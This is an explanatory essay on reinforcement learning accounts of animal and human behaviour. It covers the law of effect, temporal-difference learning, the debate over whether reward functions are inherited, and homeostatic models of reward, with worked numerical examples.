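# Reward and Intelligence in Reinforcement Learning Accounts of Animal and Human Behaviour

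## Reward, value and intelligence in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is a theory of how an agent, meaning anything that senses its surroundings and acts on them, learns from the good and bad results of its behaviour. Computer scientists use it to build programs that learn by trial and error, and psychologists and neuroscientists use it to explain how animals and people learn. According to *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, the mainstream view in psychology and neuroscience is now that humans and other animals are reinforcement learners.

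Suppose a mouse in a cage hears a tone, and a moment later a piece of cheese drops into its dish. At first the tone means nothing to the mouse, but after enough repetitions it runs to the dish as soon as the tone starts. It has learned that the tone predicts cheese, which it already wanted before the experiment began.

Much of what looks clever in animals fits that pattern, in which the wants come first and learning finds better ways to satisfy them. Human behaviour is harder to explain this way. Someone may spend ten years on a mathematical proof, or give up a good salary to do what seems right, and nobody is born wanting to do either. Such wants may be indirect ways of getting food, comfort and company, or thinking may change what counts as rewarding. Researchers who share the same mathematics disagree about whether intelligence only serves rewards fixed by inheritance or also helps to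 set them.

### From Thorndike's cats to a theory of learning

In the late 1890s the American psychologist Edward Thorndike shut hungry cats in wooden crates, put food outside, and timed their escapes. A cat would claw, bite and squeeze until it happened to pull the loop that opened the door. One cat took 160 seconds on its first trial, 30 on its second and 90 on its third, but only 6 to 8 seconds on each of the last four of its 24 trials. With another crate, Thorndike let the cat out whenever it licked itself, and the cats came to lick themselves soon after he put them in. Licking has no sensible connection with getting out of a box, so insight into how the box worked can't explain the result.

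Thorndike stated the law of effect in 1911. Under this law, satisfaction after an animal's response to a situation strengthens the connection between the situation and the response, and discomfort weakens it. The greater the satisfaction or discomfort, the greater the change. He defined a satisfying state by behaviour, as one that the animal does nothing to avoid and often works to reach or keep. He also saw that satisfaction is a poor guide to what is good for the animal, since people find overeating and alcohol satisfying.

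The law does not specify when learning should stop. Later experiments showed that a reward teaches an animal only if the animal did not expect it, and in 1972 Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner built a model in which the gap between the predicted and the actual outcome drives learning. Applied mathematicians had meanwhile been working on a separate problem, how an artificial agent should choose when its actions affect what happens next (Collins, 2024, *Reinforcement Learning*, Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science). Temporal-difference methods learn from the gap between one prediction and the next. In a 1988 paper on these methods, the computer scientist Richard Sutton traced their earliest well-known use to Arthur Samuel's 1959 checkers program, which evaluated two successive board positions and used the difference to correct the earlier evaluation. Psychology and computing came together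 in the 1990s, when neuroscientists found that the brain chemical dopamine behaves much like the error term in such a program.

### Reward and value

In the cheese experiment, the mouse is the agent. Its state is everything about its situation that is relevant to choosing what to do, such as whether the tone is on. An action is anything the mouse can choose to do, and a policy maps states to actions, for instance "run to the dish when the tone starts".

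The reward signal is the momentary quantity, positive or negative, that the learning system uses to strengthen or weaken what it just did. The reward function is the rule that assigns an amount of reward to each event or state: 1 for cheese, say, 0 for a tone and −2 for an electric shock. Value is different again. It is the total future reward that the agent expects from a state or an action, which Collins writes as

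E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

where r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward one step later, and so on. E stands for the average over everything the agent is unsure of. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes distant rewards count for less. If γ is 0.9, cheese worth 1 that is two steps away adds only 0.81.

In *Reinforcement learning*, a guide for philosophers of mind, Haas uses a cup of coffee to distinguish reward from value. Drinking the coffee may be rewarding. Grinding the beans almost certainly isn't, but it still has a high value because it is a step towards drinking the coffee. A great deal of human effort is likewise a step towards something else, so people's hard work at a task is weak evidence that they find it rewarding in itself.

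Aronowitz (2024) argues in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities* that the values of humans and other animals lie partly in how they divide the possibilities into states before choosing, and partly in the numbers they attach to outcomes.

### How the tone acquires its value

The simplest temporal-difference rule, as it appears in Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook chapter *Temporal-Difference Learning*, is

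V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

Here s is the state the agent has just left, and s′ is the state it has just entered. V(s) and V(s′) are the agent's current estimates of their values, r is the reward it received on the way, and γ is again the discount factor. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far a single experience moves the estimate. The arrow means that the quantity on the right replaces the one on the left. The part in square brackets is the prediction error, which is the reward the agent received plus the future reward it now expects, minus what it had expected before.

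For the mouse, s is the tone and s′ is the arrival of the cheese. The trial ends there, so V(s′) is 0 and the discount factor has no effect. Let the cheese be worth 1 and the learning rate be 0.5.

| Pairing of tone and cheese | Tone's value before | Prediction error | Tone's value after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.875 |

Each error is half the size of the previous one, and the tone's value gradually rises towards 1. Learning slows automatically as the cheese becomes less surprising, a feature Thorndike's law lacked. If the tone then sounds and no cheese comes, the error is 0 − 0.875, and the tone's value drops to about 0.44. The mouse example comes from *Evidentialism about Reward* (de Font-Reaulx, 2026), which leaves out the learning rate for simplicity. This is equivalent to setting the rate at 1, so the mouse learns the tone's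 full value from a single pairing.

The term γV(s′) has no effect in this example, but it lets an agent learn before the final outcome arrives. Haas illustrates this with a weather forecasting example that goes back to Sutton. On Monday a forecaster gives a 90% chance of rain on Saturday, and on Tuesday lowers it to 60%. The forecaster can then learn that Monday's estimate was probably too high, without waiting for Saturday.

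In the table, learning changes only V. The reward of 1 for cheese comes from outside the rule, which cannot change it. Some other process in the brain might still change rewards, but successful learning of this kind is not evidence of such a process.

### Cached values and planning

The tone's value is a cached value, a running summary of past experience without the details. Cached values are quick to use but slow to correct. Researchers call learning that relies on them model-free learning. Suppose the mouse has learned to press a lever for cheese, then eats bad cheese somewhere else and falls ill. If it relies on cached values alone, it will go back and press the lever, because nothing has yet happened there to lower the value of pressing.

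A mouse can do better if it has a model of its world, meaning stored knowledge of where actions lead and what rewards they bring. Using model-based choice, it can work out that the lever leads to cheese and that cheese now leads to illness, and refuse to press the lever on its very next visit. In Collins's human example, one restaurant requires a $2 bus ticket, costs $30 and is rated 8 out of 10, while another is next door, costs $50 and is rated 10 out of 10. A person can compare them without having eaten at either.

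Collins warns of growing evidence against a neat match between cached values and habit, and between models and deliberate, goal-directed action. People also learn in other ways, such as by holding an explicit rule in working memory, so a person's improvement at a task does not always come from a reinforcement learning process.

Planning can make an agent seem to want different things when only its predictions have changed. The sick mouse avoids cheese, but its reward function may be the same as before, because illness was always bad and the mouse has now learned that cheese can cause it. Many human changes of heart could be similar. A person who gives up smoking after reading about lung cancer needn't have acquired a new basic want. To show that thinking sets rewards, researchers would need a case where the reward function r itself changes, and they often can't distinguish that from a change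 in predictions by observing behaviour alone.

### Primary and secondary reward

A primary reward, such as food, warmth or relief from pain, is rewarding without prior learning. A secondary reward, such as money, becomes rewarding by being paired with a primary one. The temporal-difference rule shows how this can happen even when the primary reward doesn't immediately follow. Suppose a light now comes on before the tone, when the tone's value is 0.875, and no reward arrives between them. With a discount factor of 0.9, the prediction error when the tone starts is 0 + 0.9 × 0.875 − 0, or about 0.79, and the light's value rises from 0 to about 0.39. The mouse now values the light, although cheese has never come straight after it. Money could gain value in the same way, through a longer chain of events leading to a meal.

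Value of this kind depends on continued primary reward. If the cheese stops coming, the tone's value halves on every trial, from 0.875 to 0.44, 0.22 and 0.11, and the light's value then falls too. This suggests a rough test for any human want, which is to cut its links to primary reward and see whether it fades. The test is hard to run on people because learning may be slow, and because an activity such as research brings pay, status and company along with any other rewards.

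Collins also lists more abstract reinforcers, such as gaining information or reaching a goal that brings no external reward. These are hard cases for the view that all rewards are inherited. Its defenders can reply that curiosity is itself a primary reward, or that reaching goals has so often led to good things that it has become a secondary one. Both replies are reasonable, but if defenders can use them to explain any want, the view risks predicting nothing.

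### What the word "intelligence" covers

McCarthy (2007), in *What is Artificial Intelligence?*, defined intelligence as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world". McCarthy, a founder of artificial intelligence research, meant the definition to cover people and many animals as well as some machines, in varying kinds and degrees. It fits the mouse, because estimating the value of a tone and working out where a lever leads are both computations that help the mouse get cheese.

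The definition takes goals as given, but it doesn't establish that rewards are fixed. Defining intelligence by what it is good at doesn't rule out other effects, and the reasoning that helps a person achieve a goal might also lead her to drop it or take up another. The definition can't settle whether reasoning can also change wants that serve no further want, because that depends on how minds work.

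### Three questions about reward

People who claim that reward drives behaviour may mean any of three things.

They may mean that reward signals train behaviour. There is strong evidence for this, beginning with Thorndike's experiments on cats, and all sides in the dispute accept some version of it, regardless of how much of human learning they think it covers.

They may mean that inheritance fixes the reward function. This doesn't follow from the claim about training, because the learning rule works equally well whatever supplies r. Engineers write an artificial learner's reward function by hand, but nobody does that for a mouse. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reasonably infers that evolution must have produced some kind of intrinsic preferences, but a starting set of preferences could still leave room for later additions. A fixed function can also give different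 rewards for the same thing at different times. Under a single inherited rule that takes hunger into account, cheese might be worth 1 to a hungry mouse and almost nothing to a full one.

They may also mean that reward is what the agent aims at. A signal can shape an agent without being its target. A mouse that runs to a dish might be after the cheese, the taste, or the burst of reward signal in its brain, and in an ordinary cage all of these produce the same run. The forum post *Reward Function Design* explains that a common type of artificial learner generally judges elaborate plans by its learned value estimates, not by the reward function that trained them, and that the two can diverge in unfamiliar situations. De Font-Reaulx argues that standard reinforcement learning hides this distinction by using the same quantity both to teach the agent and as what the agent tries to maximise.

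The main views of reward in animals and people differ on whether the reward function is inherited and on whether reward is what the mind aims at. Nativism about reward holds that animals and people inherit their reward function and that learning only finds better ways to satisfy it. On the homeostatic view, reward is a reduction in the distance between the body's present state and its setpoints, the desired levels of quantities such as hydration. The goal-based view holds that acquired goals determine what is rewarding, so people can give new outcomes value by adopting a goal. *Reward function compression facilitates goal-dependent reinforcement learning* (2025) treats this process as constructing a new reward function. Evidentialism about reward, which de Font-Reaulx defends, holds that reward signals are evidence about a deeper value that the mind tries to track, rather than what the mind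 aims at.

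## The view that intelligence serves inherited rewards

Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) argue in *Reward is enough* that every ability associated with intelligence serves the maximisation of reward. They use the example of a squirrel, which must recognise good nuts, handle them, bury them, remember where they are, and mislead other squirrels that might dig them up, all to get through the winter. The squirrel's only reward may be reduced hunger, and its perception, planning, memory and bluffing all help it to get more of that reward.

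Nativism about reward is the further claim that the squirrel inherits the rule that makes hunger bad and food good. *Reward is enough* is mostly about what intelligence is for. The case for inheritance comes mainly from simulations of evolution and experiments on curiosity in animals.

### Many abilities from one reward

Silver and colleagues, who worked at the AI company DeepMind, think reward explains why an ability exists as well as what it does. For example, animals need to tell crocodiles from logs, a problem in visual classification, because crocodiles eat them.

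Their main evidence is AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned board games by playing them. Earlier researchers on the game of Go had worked separately on openings, tactics and endgames, and had struggled to combine them. AlphaZero had one reward signal, which stayed at 0 until the last move and then became +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. From this it learned new opening sequences and how to play safe when ahead. In chess the same method produced other skills, such as protecting the king.

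The paper also makes a bolder claim, that the choice of reward hardly matters. Suppose an agent gets +1 for each round pebble it collects. To collect a great many, it might have to understand tides, persuade people to help, invent quarrying tools or build a company. Rewards based on hunger, pain or pebbles would then lead to similar abilities, because an agent needs those abilities to get a lot of anything in a complicated world.

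How much intelligence a reward demands depends heavily on the environment. A squirrel whose dish is always full can keep its hunger low with almost no memory or cunning, even though it has the same reward function as a wild squirrel. Silver and colleagues accept this and limit their claim to rich environments such as the natural world. AlphaZero doesn't test their claim that even a reward for collecting pebbles could produce intelligence, since it was rewarded for winning in every game and only the game changed.

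Sutton, a co-author of the paper, defended a similar view in *Richard Sutton*, a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He described intelligence as changing one's actions to get more reward out of the stream of experience. He also thought that anyone who understood a squirrel would be almost all the way to understanding human intelligence, with language only a thin layer on top. Long human projects fit this view because signs of progress acquire learned value, as the tone in the mouse's cage did. The founder of a company may wait ten years for a payoff, but each sign of progress raises the payoff she expects, and that rise rewards the step that caused it.

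Patel objected that people learn much of what they know from each other. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues that an Arctic hunter can't reason out how to find, kill and safely prepare a seal, and has to copy his elders. Sutton agreed that people copy each other but called imitation a small addition to trial-and-error learning. Nativists don't need to settle this disagreement, because a hunter who learned everything by imitation might still want the seal only for food and warmth.

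### How evolution could produce a reward function

Sutton also told Patel that the reward function is arbitrary. It could be winning at chess, getting nuts or, for animals in general, gaining pleasure and avoiding pain. But an animal needs a reward function that helps it survive and reproduce. Batali and Grundy (1996), in *Modeling the Evolution of Motivation*, argued that learning can improve an animal's behaviour only if the animal has an innate way of judging how its actions affect its reproduction. They gave the example of pain, since many things that damage an animal also hurt.

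The simplest candidate is a reward function that copies fitness, giving reward for reproductive success and nothing else. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, tested whether evolution could do better. They defined the best reward function as

r* = argmax E[F(h)]

where h is the whole life history of an agent that learns from a candidate reward function r in a randomly chosen environment. F(h) is the fitness of that life, E is the average over environments and chance events, and "argmax" picks out the r with the highest average. The agent learns from r and has no access to F. It searches for good behaviour during its life, while the researchers, standing in for evolution, search for the reward function that leads to the fittest lives.

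In one experiment, agents lived for 75,000 time steps on a grid of 36 squares, with food in one corner and water in another. Fitness rose by one for every step on which the agent wasn't hungry. Drinking added nothing to fitness, but a thirsty agent couldn't eat. The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions, all based only on whether the agent was hungry or thirsty, and this one did best:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
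|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

A hungry agent receives 0.04 more reward when it isn't thirsty, even though water has no fitness value of its own. Every reward function that outperformed the best fitness-based one penalised thirst in hungry agents. The size of the penalty mattered, because some reward functions made agents so keen to avoid thirst that they ate too little.

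In every environment, an agent had to drink in order to eat, and the best reward function reflected this. The location of the water varied between environments, so each agent had to learn it. Nativists can likewise say that a real animal's rewards reflect the lasting features of its species' world and that the animal learns the local details.

An agent with unlimited time and perfect information might work out from fitness alone that it should drink. Real learners have short lives and see only part of their surroundings, so they benefit from rewards for useful steps along the way. In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Singh, Lewis and colleagues quote the economists Larry Samuelson and Jeroen Swinkels, who make this point about humans. Someone who fully understood the world would do best, in evolutionary terms, by caring only about the number of her descendants. People lack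 that understanding, so caring about eating and sex for their own sake gives them an evolutionary advantage. A nativist can therefore hold that evolution shaped people's rewards without supposing that anyone wants to spread their genes.

These searches differ greatly from natural selection because they tested a list of reward functions, with no births or deaths. *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action* (2024) comes closer. Its simulated agents inherit reward functions from their parents, and whether they reproduce or die depends on their age and energy. Simulations like these make inherited reward functions plausible, but they can't show that animals never revise their reward functions, because the simulated agents had no way to revise theirs.

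### Curiosity and play

In 1950 the psychologist Harry Harlow described rhesus monkeys that worked for hours on mechanical puzzles without any outside reward. He argued that they had a drive to manipulate things. Singh and colleagues later reviewed similar findings. Hungry rats sometimes explored unfamiliar places instead of eating, and would cross electrified grids to reach them. Monkeys pressed a bar for a chance to look out of a window.

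Curiosity is probably a primary reward, which means that a puzzle can be rewarding without having come to predict food or comfort. Children explore very soon after birth, before they have had much chance to connect exploring with anything else. Exploration also stays rewarding without further pairing with a primary reward, unlike the tone in the mouse's cage. Nativists who call curiosity a primary reward are therefore making a claim that this evidence could have contradicted.

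Singh and colleagues also showed how a reward for play could evolve. Their agents lived with two boxes. A closed box normally contained food, but once an agent opened it, the food escaped unless the agent ate it at the next step. In one version there was no food for the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step life, a crude imitation of childhood. The researchers searched through 54,000 reward functions. The best one gave a hungry agent −0.05 on most steps but only −0.01 when a box was half open, so agents opened boxes long before there was anything to eat. When food appeared, these agents were already practised at opening boxes, while agents with a fitness-based reward were only starting to learn that opening a box led to food.

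In another experiment, a simulated bird searched three corridors, one of which had a worm at the end. The bird couldn't see the worm until reaching it, and after each meal a new worm appeared in one of the other corridors. The researchers added a reward for novelty, equal to 1 − 1/c, where c is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same situation.

| Reward function | Average worms eaten in 10,000 steps |
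|---|---|
| Eating only | 1.1 |
| No reward, so random behaviour | 60.5 |
| Eating and novelty, with the best weights | 408.7 |

The bird rewarded only for eating worms did worse than one that moved at random. Its model of the world kept predicting worms where it had found them before, so the bird got stuck. The best reward function gave novelty a weight of 0.989 and eating only 0.147. Singh and colleagues chose this measure of novelty because they expected it to help, so the result shows that curiosity can help, but not that evolution had to produce it.

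For an agent rewarded for novelty, a corridor is dull just after a visit and attractive again later, even though the agent's reward function stays the same. Similarly, a person with an inherited liking for new problems could move from crosswords to chess to a mathematical proof that takes ten years, without any change in her reward function.

### How innate circuits could reward a thought

Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, argues in *New version of Intro to Brain-Like AGI Safety* that all human desires, including compassion and a sense of justice, come directly or indirectly from an innate reward function. He places its centre in the hypothalamus and brainstem, at the base of the brain, and argues that most of the rest of the brain, including the cortex, learns from scratch during a person's life.

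One difficulty with this division is that genes can build a circuit that responds to sugar on the tongue, but it is hard to see how they could build one that responds to the idea of a sweet shop. Each person learns that idea separately, and genes cannot specify in advance which brain cells will come to represent it.

Byrnes's solution is a set of learned predictors between the two parts. Suppose someone thinks of eating a sweet. Her predictors have learned that thoughts like this usually come before a sweet taste, so they forecast one. The innate part responds to the forecast and to other information, such as how hungry she is, and marks the thought as good or bad. A good thought stays and may lead to action, while a bad one gives way to another. This lets inherited circuits evaluate plans about things that didn't exist when the circuits evolved.

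On this account, even a hunger striker's desire for freedom comes from innate drives, including social ones such as pride, which in this case are stronger than hunger. Reasoning still matters because the reward a person gets depends partly on what she is thinking. A new argument can make an old plan feel bad by bringing its consequences to mind, although the innate rule that determines how rewarding those thoughts are stays the same.

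The model is a hypothesis that goes well beyond what neuroscientists agree on, although Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* endorses its main division. Research on rodents gives it some support by showing that small groups of cells in the hypothalamus control parenting and aggression, which makes innate social drives in people more plausible. Byrnes points out that a learning program whose reward was always 0 would behave randomly forever and never begin to fight for justice. This is a good argument that a learner needs some reward to start with, but it doesn't show that learning can't add to that reward later.

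### Which goals can a reward express?

According to Sutton's reward hypothesis, all goals and purposes amount to maximising the expected total of a single reward signal. The hypothesis concerns which goals rewards can express, whereas *Reward is enough* concerns the abilities that come from pursuing such a goal. Researchers can test the hypothesis mathematically by looking for goals that no reward function can express.

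In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) found goals that no Markov reward can express. A Markov reward depends on the agent's current state and action but not on its earlier history. In one of their examples, an agent on a grid should always move in the same direction, whichever direction that is. In another, an agent should take different actions in two states.

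In the second example, a mouse passes through two rooms, each with a left and a right lever, and the goal is to press the left lever in one room and the right lever in the other. The levers give rewards of L₁ and R₁ in the first room and L₂ and R₂ in the second. The two good policies earn L₁ + R₂ and R₁ + L₂, and the two bad ones earn L₁ + L₂ and R₁ + R₂. Both pairs add up to the same total, so the good policies can't both earn more than both of the bad ones.

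If the mouse remembers its first choice, and that memory counts as part of its state, the reward can then favour the other side and the problem disappears. Animals have memories, so examples like this are only a limited threat to nativism. Abel and colleagues also show that, for some tasks, a suitable reward function exists in each of several environments, but no single one works in all of them. This is a bigger problem for an inherited reward function, because evolution has to fit it to many environments at once. Some useful goals may therefore be impossible to specify with any simple inherited rule.

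Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly when the hypothesis holds. They treat a goal as a set of preferences between possible histories, including gambles between them. A Markov reward can express those preferences if and only if they satisfy five axioms, of which the first four come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of rational choice:

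- **Completeness.** Given any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- **Transitivity.** If A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- **Independence.** An agent that prefers A to B also prefers a gamble that includes A to the same gamble with B in its place.
- **Continuity.** If A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
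- **Temporal γ-indifference.** Putting the same event t in front of two histories multiplies the difference in their worth by γ(t), a number from 0 to 1 that depends only on t.

When all five hold, the worth u of an event t followed by a history h is

u(t, then h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

This is the usual sum of present reward and discounted future reward, except that the discount can vary with the event. The goal of pressing opposite levers breaks the fifth axiom. Whichever lever is pressed first, the other becomes the better second choice, but multiplying the difference in value between two choices by a number from 0 to 1 can't reverse which one is better.

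If only the first four axioms hold, a reward function still exists, but the reward for an event may depend on everything that happened before it. Calculating that reward could require a complete memory of the agent's life, which no brain has.

Psychologists such as Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky have shown that people's choices often depart from von Neumann and Morgenstern's model. Bowling and colleagues reply that an agent can have a rational goal and pursue it imperfectly. That is a good answer for engineers who want to know which goals they can express as rewards, but it is less useful to nativists, who want to explain how people actually behave.

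Completeness is also doubtful for some human goals. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that the reward hypothesis excludes goals that an agent can't compare or measure on a common scale. A judge torn between justice and mercy may prefer neither without being indifferent, since a small improvement on one side might not decide the choice.

### Drives that conflict

*Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2021) raises a related problem for *Reward is enough*. Animals have to deal with hunger, thirst, pain and social life, which often make conflicting demands. Silver and colleagues had written that a single reward can represent a weighted combination of objectives. Vamplew and colleagues reply that adding up weighted objectives rules out some sensible choices.

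Suppose an animal can have 10 units of food and no water, 10 units of water and no food, or 4 units of each. If it needs both, it should take the balanced option. If food has a weight of w and water a weight of 1 − w, the balanced option scores 4 whatever w is, but the better of the other two scores at least 5, so no choice of weights leads the animal to take 4 of each.

However, a single number doesn't have to be a weighted sum. Multiplying food by water gives the balanced option 16 and the others 0. The best reward function in the food-and-water simulation wasn't a weighted sum either, since relief from thirst raised the reward of a hungry agent and lowered that of a well-fed one.

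Strict priorities are a more serious problem. An animal that put safety from injury above any amount of food would violate the continuity axiom. It would prefer a safe small meal to any gamble between a safe large meal and an injury, however unlikely the injury, so there would be no break-even point. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) works out when a Markov reward can express goals that have several objectives or depend on attitudes to risk. Experiments are needed to determine whether animals have strict priorities. The rats that crossed electrified grids to explore were evidently willing to trade some pain for novelty.

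Vamplew and colleagues also argue that one signal can't combine pain and hunger, because pain needs an immediate response while hunger can wait for hours or days. This is less convincing, because a single signal could react quickly to injury and slowly to an empty stomach. Their argument about flexibility is better. An agent that keeps its rewards separate can learn about water while looking for food and change its behaviour almost at once when its priorities change, whereas one that receives only the combined total can't tell which part came from water.

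Nativists can accept most of Vamplew and colleagues' argument, because it opposes having only one reward and a person could inherit many. Vamplew and colleagues describe hunger, thirst and sexual satisfaction as innate goals, and they allow that evolution, with the single objective of reproduction, produced animals with many separate rewards. But if inherited drives conflict and no inherited rule ranks them, something else has to decide between them, and reasoning is an obvious candidate.

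### Can the view explain too much?

Critics can also charge that the view is empty, because any behaviour maximises some reward. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) gives a simple way to construct such a reward for any fixed pattern of behaviour, by assigning +1 to each action that follows the pattern and −1 to every other action. Even a squirrel that threw all its nuts into a river would maximise a reward for doing so. If nativists can choose the reward function after seeing the behaviour, no observation could count against them.

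Silver and colleagues accept that someone can always pick a reward to fit a behaviour, but they propose the stronger hypothesis that abilities such as planning arise from rewards that nobody chose for that purpose. AlphaZero is an example, because its reward depended only on wins and losses, yet it learned opening strategies.

Researchers can't look up an animal's or a person's reward function, so they need evidence for it besides the behaviour they want to explain. Psychologists can test other wants the way they tested curiosity, and neuroscientists can look for innate circuits behind a proposed drive, as they have for parenting in rodents.

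The nativist explanation of the desire for justice hasn't yet passed tests of this kind. Byrnes may be right that social drives motivate a hunger strike for freedom, but pride could also explain a hunger strike for almost any cause that other people admire. To make this explanation testable, nativists would have to describe the drives precisely enough to predict which causes people would never come to care about.

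## The view that reward measures the relief of bodily needs

AlphaZero receives a reward of +1 for winning a game because someone wrote that rule. An animal's environment provides no such score. The animal tastes an apple or feels the warmth of a fire, and has to work out for itself what each is worth. Juechems and Summerfield (2019) call this the reward paradox in *Where does value come from?*

Nativists can answer that evolution built circuits to turn tastes and touches into reward. Juechems and Summerfield accept this for basic drives such as hunger and fatigue, but the same sensation can be worth different amounts at different times. A hamburger is worth less to someone who has just eaten or is nervous before an exam. Food also stays in the body and changes what the animal needs next, whereas the points in a video game disappear once the program has learned from them. These changes in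 need and value tend to be hard to see in laboratory work, because researchers usually stop a session when a monkey is no longer thirsty enough to work for water.

The homeostatic view links reward to the body's setpoints. That link would give nativists some of the independent evidence they need, because researchers can measure an animal's temperature or salt level without watching its choices.

### From Hull's drives to a formula

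In 1943 the psychologist Clark Hull proposed that bodily deficits create drives, and that animals learn to repeat whatever reduces a drive. Drive reduction became the leading theory of motivation in the 1940s and 1950s, but several findings counted against it. Food injected into a vein relieves hunger without being rewarding. Animals work for saccharin, which has no calories, and people work for money, which relieves no deficit directly. Animals also eat and drink before a deficit develops.

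Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, revived Hull's idea by joining it to reinforcement learning. They treat the body as a point in a space with one dimension for each regulated quantity, such as glucose or temperature. Drive is the distance from that point to the setpoint:

D(H) = (Σ |hᵢ* − hᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/m)

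H is the body's present state, hᵢ is the present level of quantity i, and hᵢ* is its setpoint. The symbol Σ means a sum over all the quantities, and the numbers n and m control how the deficits combine. If a meal or a drink changes the body by K, its reward is the resulting fall in drive:

r(H, K) = D(H) − D(H + K)

When n and m are both 2, the drive is the ordinary straight-line distance. Suppose an animal is short of 1 unit of food and 3 units of water. Its drive is √(1² + 3²), or 3.16. One unit of food would lower this to 3, for a reward of only 0.16. Water earns much more:

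| Drink | Drive before | Drive after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| First unit of water | 3.16 | 2.24 | 0.93 |
| Second unit | 2.24 | 1.41 | 0.82 |
| Third unit | 1.41 | 1.00 | 0.41 |
| Fourth unit | 1.00 | 1.41 | −0.41 |

Each drink is less rewarding than the one before, and the fourth is punishing because it overshoots the setpoint. After the third drink, a unit of food gives a reward of 1 instead of 0.16, although the animal is no hungrier, because thirst is no longer suppressing the reward of eating. Keramati and Gutkin cite similar competition between needs in real animals, in which hunger inhibits sexual behaviour and a lack of calcium reduces the appetite for phosphorus.

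These results depend on how the deficits combine. If n and m were both 1, the animal would start with a drive of 4, and each unit of food or water would bring a reward of 1, so it would have no reason to drink first. With straight-line distance, an animal short only of water would get the same reward for every unit up to the setpoint, whereas real rats work harder for food the hungrier they are. Keramati and Gutkin therefore make n larger than m, and both larger than 1. With n at 4 and m at 2, an animal short of 3 units of water gets rewards of 5, 3 and 1 from three successive drinks.

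That animal would also avoid risk, because one unit for certain gives it a reward of 5, while an even chance of two units or none gives it 4 on average. But some animals gamble when they are in need. Juechems and Summerfield describe birds that make risky foraging choices at dusk to build up the energy reserve they need to survive a cold night. In their account, this reserve is a setpoint, but under Keramati and Gutkin's preferred formula, a bird below its setpoint should take the sure meal. A bird that will die unless it reaches the reserve needs a rule that includes a threshold.

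Hamidi and Deacon (2026) make a more general form of this criticism in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*. They think a drive is better understood as a limit to stay within than as a quantity to maximise, because bodily quantities have lethal limits. A goal such as gathering food while keeping risk within the limit for survival can violate the independence and continuity axioms, in which case no single reward can express it.

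### Seeking reward and staying stable

An animal that maximises reward might still ruin its health, as an agent rewarded for the wrong thing would. Keramati and Gutkin proved that this can't happen under their definition of reward, provided that the animal discounts the future and judges correctly what food and drink will do to its body. Let D₀ be the drive at the start and D₁, D₂ and so on the drives at later steps, ending at the setpoint. The total discounted reward is

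(D₀ − D₁) + γ(D₁ − D₂) + γ²(D₂ − D₃) + … = D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

The animal cannot change D₀, so if γ is less than 1, the behaviour that earns the most reward also keeps the discounted total of later drives lowest.

Suppose an animal with a drive of 3 can reach its setpoint in two steps, passing through a drive of either 1 or 5. With γ at 0.9, the total reward is 2 + 0.9 × 1 = 2.9 for the route through 1 and −2 + 0.9 × 5 = 2.5 for the route through 5. Without discounting, the total is 3 for both routes, even though the route through 5 might kill the animal. Keramati and Gutkin offer this as a reason why animals discount future rewards.

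The proof assumes that reward is a fall in drive, so it isn't evidence that reward works this way in animals. It does show that such a reward function would be useful to inherit, because a learner that knew nothing about survival would still tend to keep itself alive.

### Taste as a forecast

Food tastes good long before digestion relieves any deficit. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that an animal uses taste and smell to estimate how much a food will relieve its body's needs, and that this estimate determines the reward. Food injected into a vein has no taste, so the estimate is zero and there is no reward. Saccharin is rewarding because its sweetness leads the animal to expect calories that saccharin doesn't provide.

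In a 1969 experiment, thirsty animals learned to peck a green key for water. The experimenter then disconnected the green key and introduced a yellow one, which delivered water into the mouths of one group and through a tube into the stomachs of the other. The animals that could taste the water soon switched to the yellow key, and pecked less as their thirst eased. The animals with stomach tubes never switched, although the water would have relieved their thirst just as well. When animals received water by both routes, the total amount determined when they stopped pecking.

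The model also addresses the other problems with Hull's theory. Money can gain value as the tone in the mouse's cage did, by predicting a primary reward. Acting before a need arises is worthwhile because it prevents a later rise in drive. In one experiment, rats received a distinctive cue before each daily injection of alcohol, which lowers body temperature. Over eight days the fall in temperature gradually disappeared. On the ninth day the cue came without the alcohol, and the rats' temperature rose above normal, so they had learned to warm themselves in preparation.

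Overeating is harder to explain. People and animals keep eating rich food after they have had enough. Keramati and Gutkin account for this by adding a fixed bonus to the reward of very tasty food, regardless of what the body needs. With the bonus, their simulated animals overshoot the setpoint, as real animals do. But the bonus is a reward that relieves no need, so adding it means giving up the claim that reward is only relief, even in the case of food.

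Evolution could supply some of an animal's estimates, such as a liking for sweetness, but not one for every food it might meet. The Transmitter's *How the brain learns about the nutrient content of food* (2026) describes a newly found pathway by which the brain could learn the rest. In the minute after eating, signals from the gut cause specialised neurons to release dopamine in the left basolateral amygdala, a region outside the usual dopamine areas. This release links the food's flavour to its nutrients.

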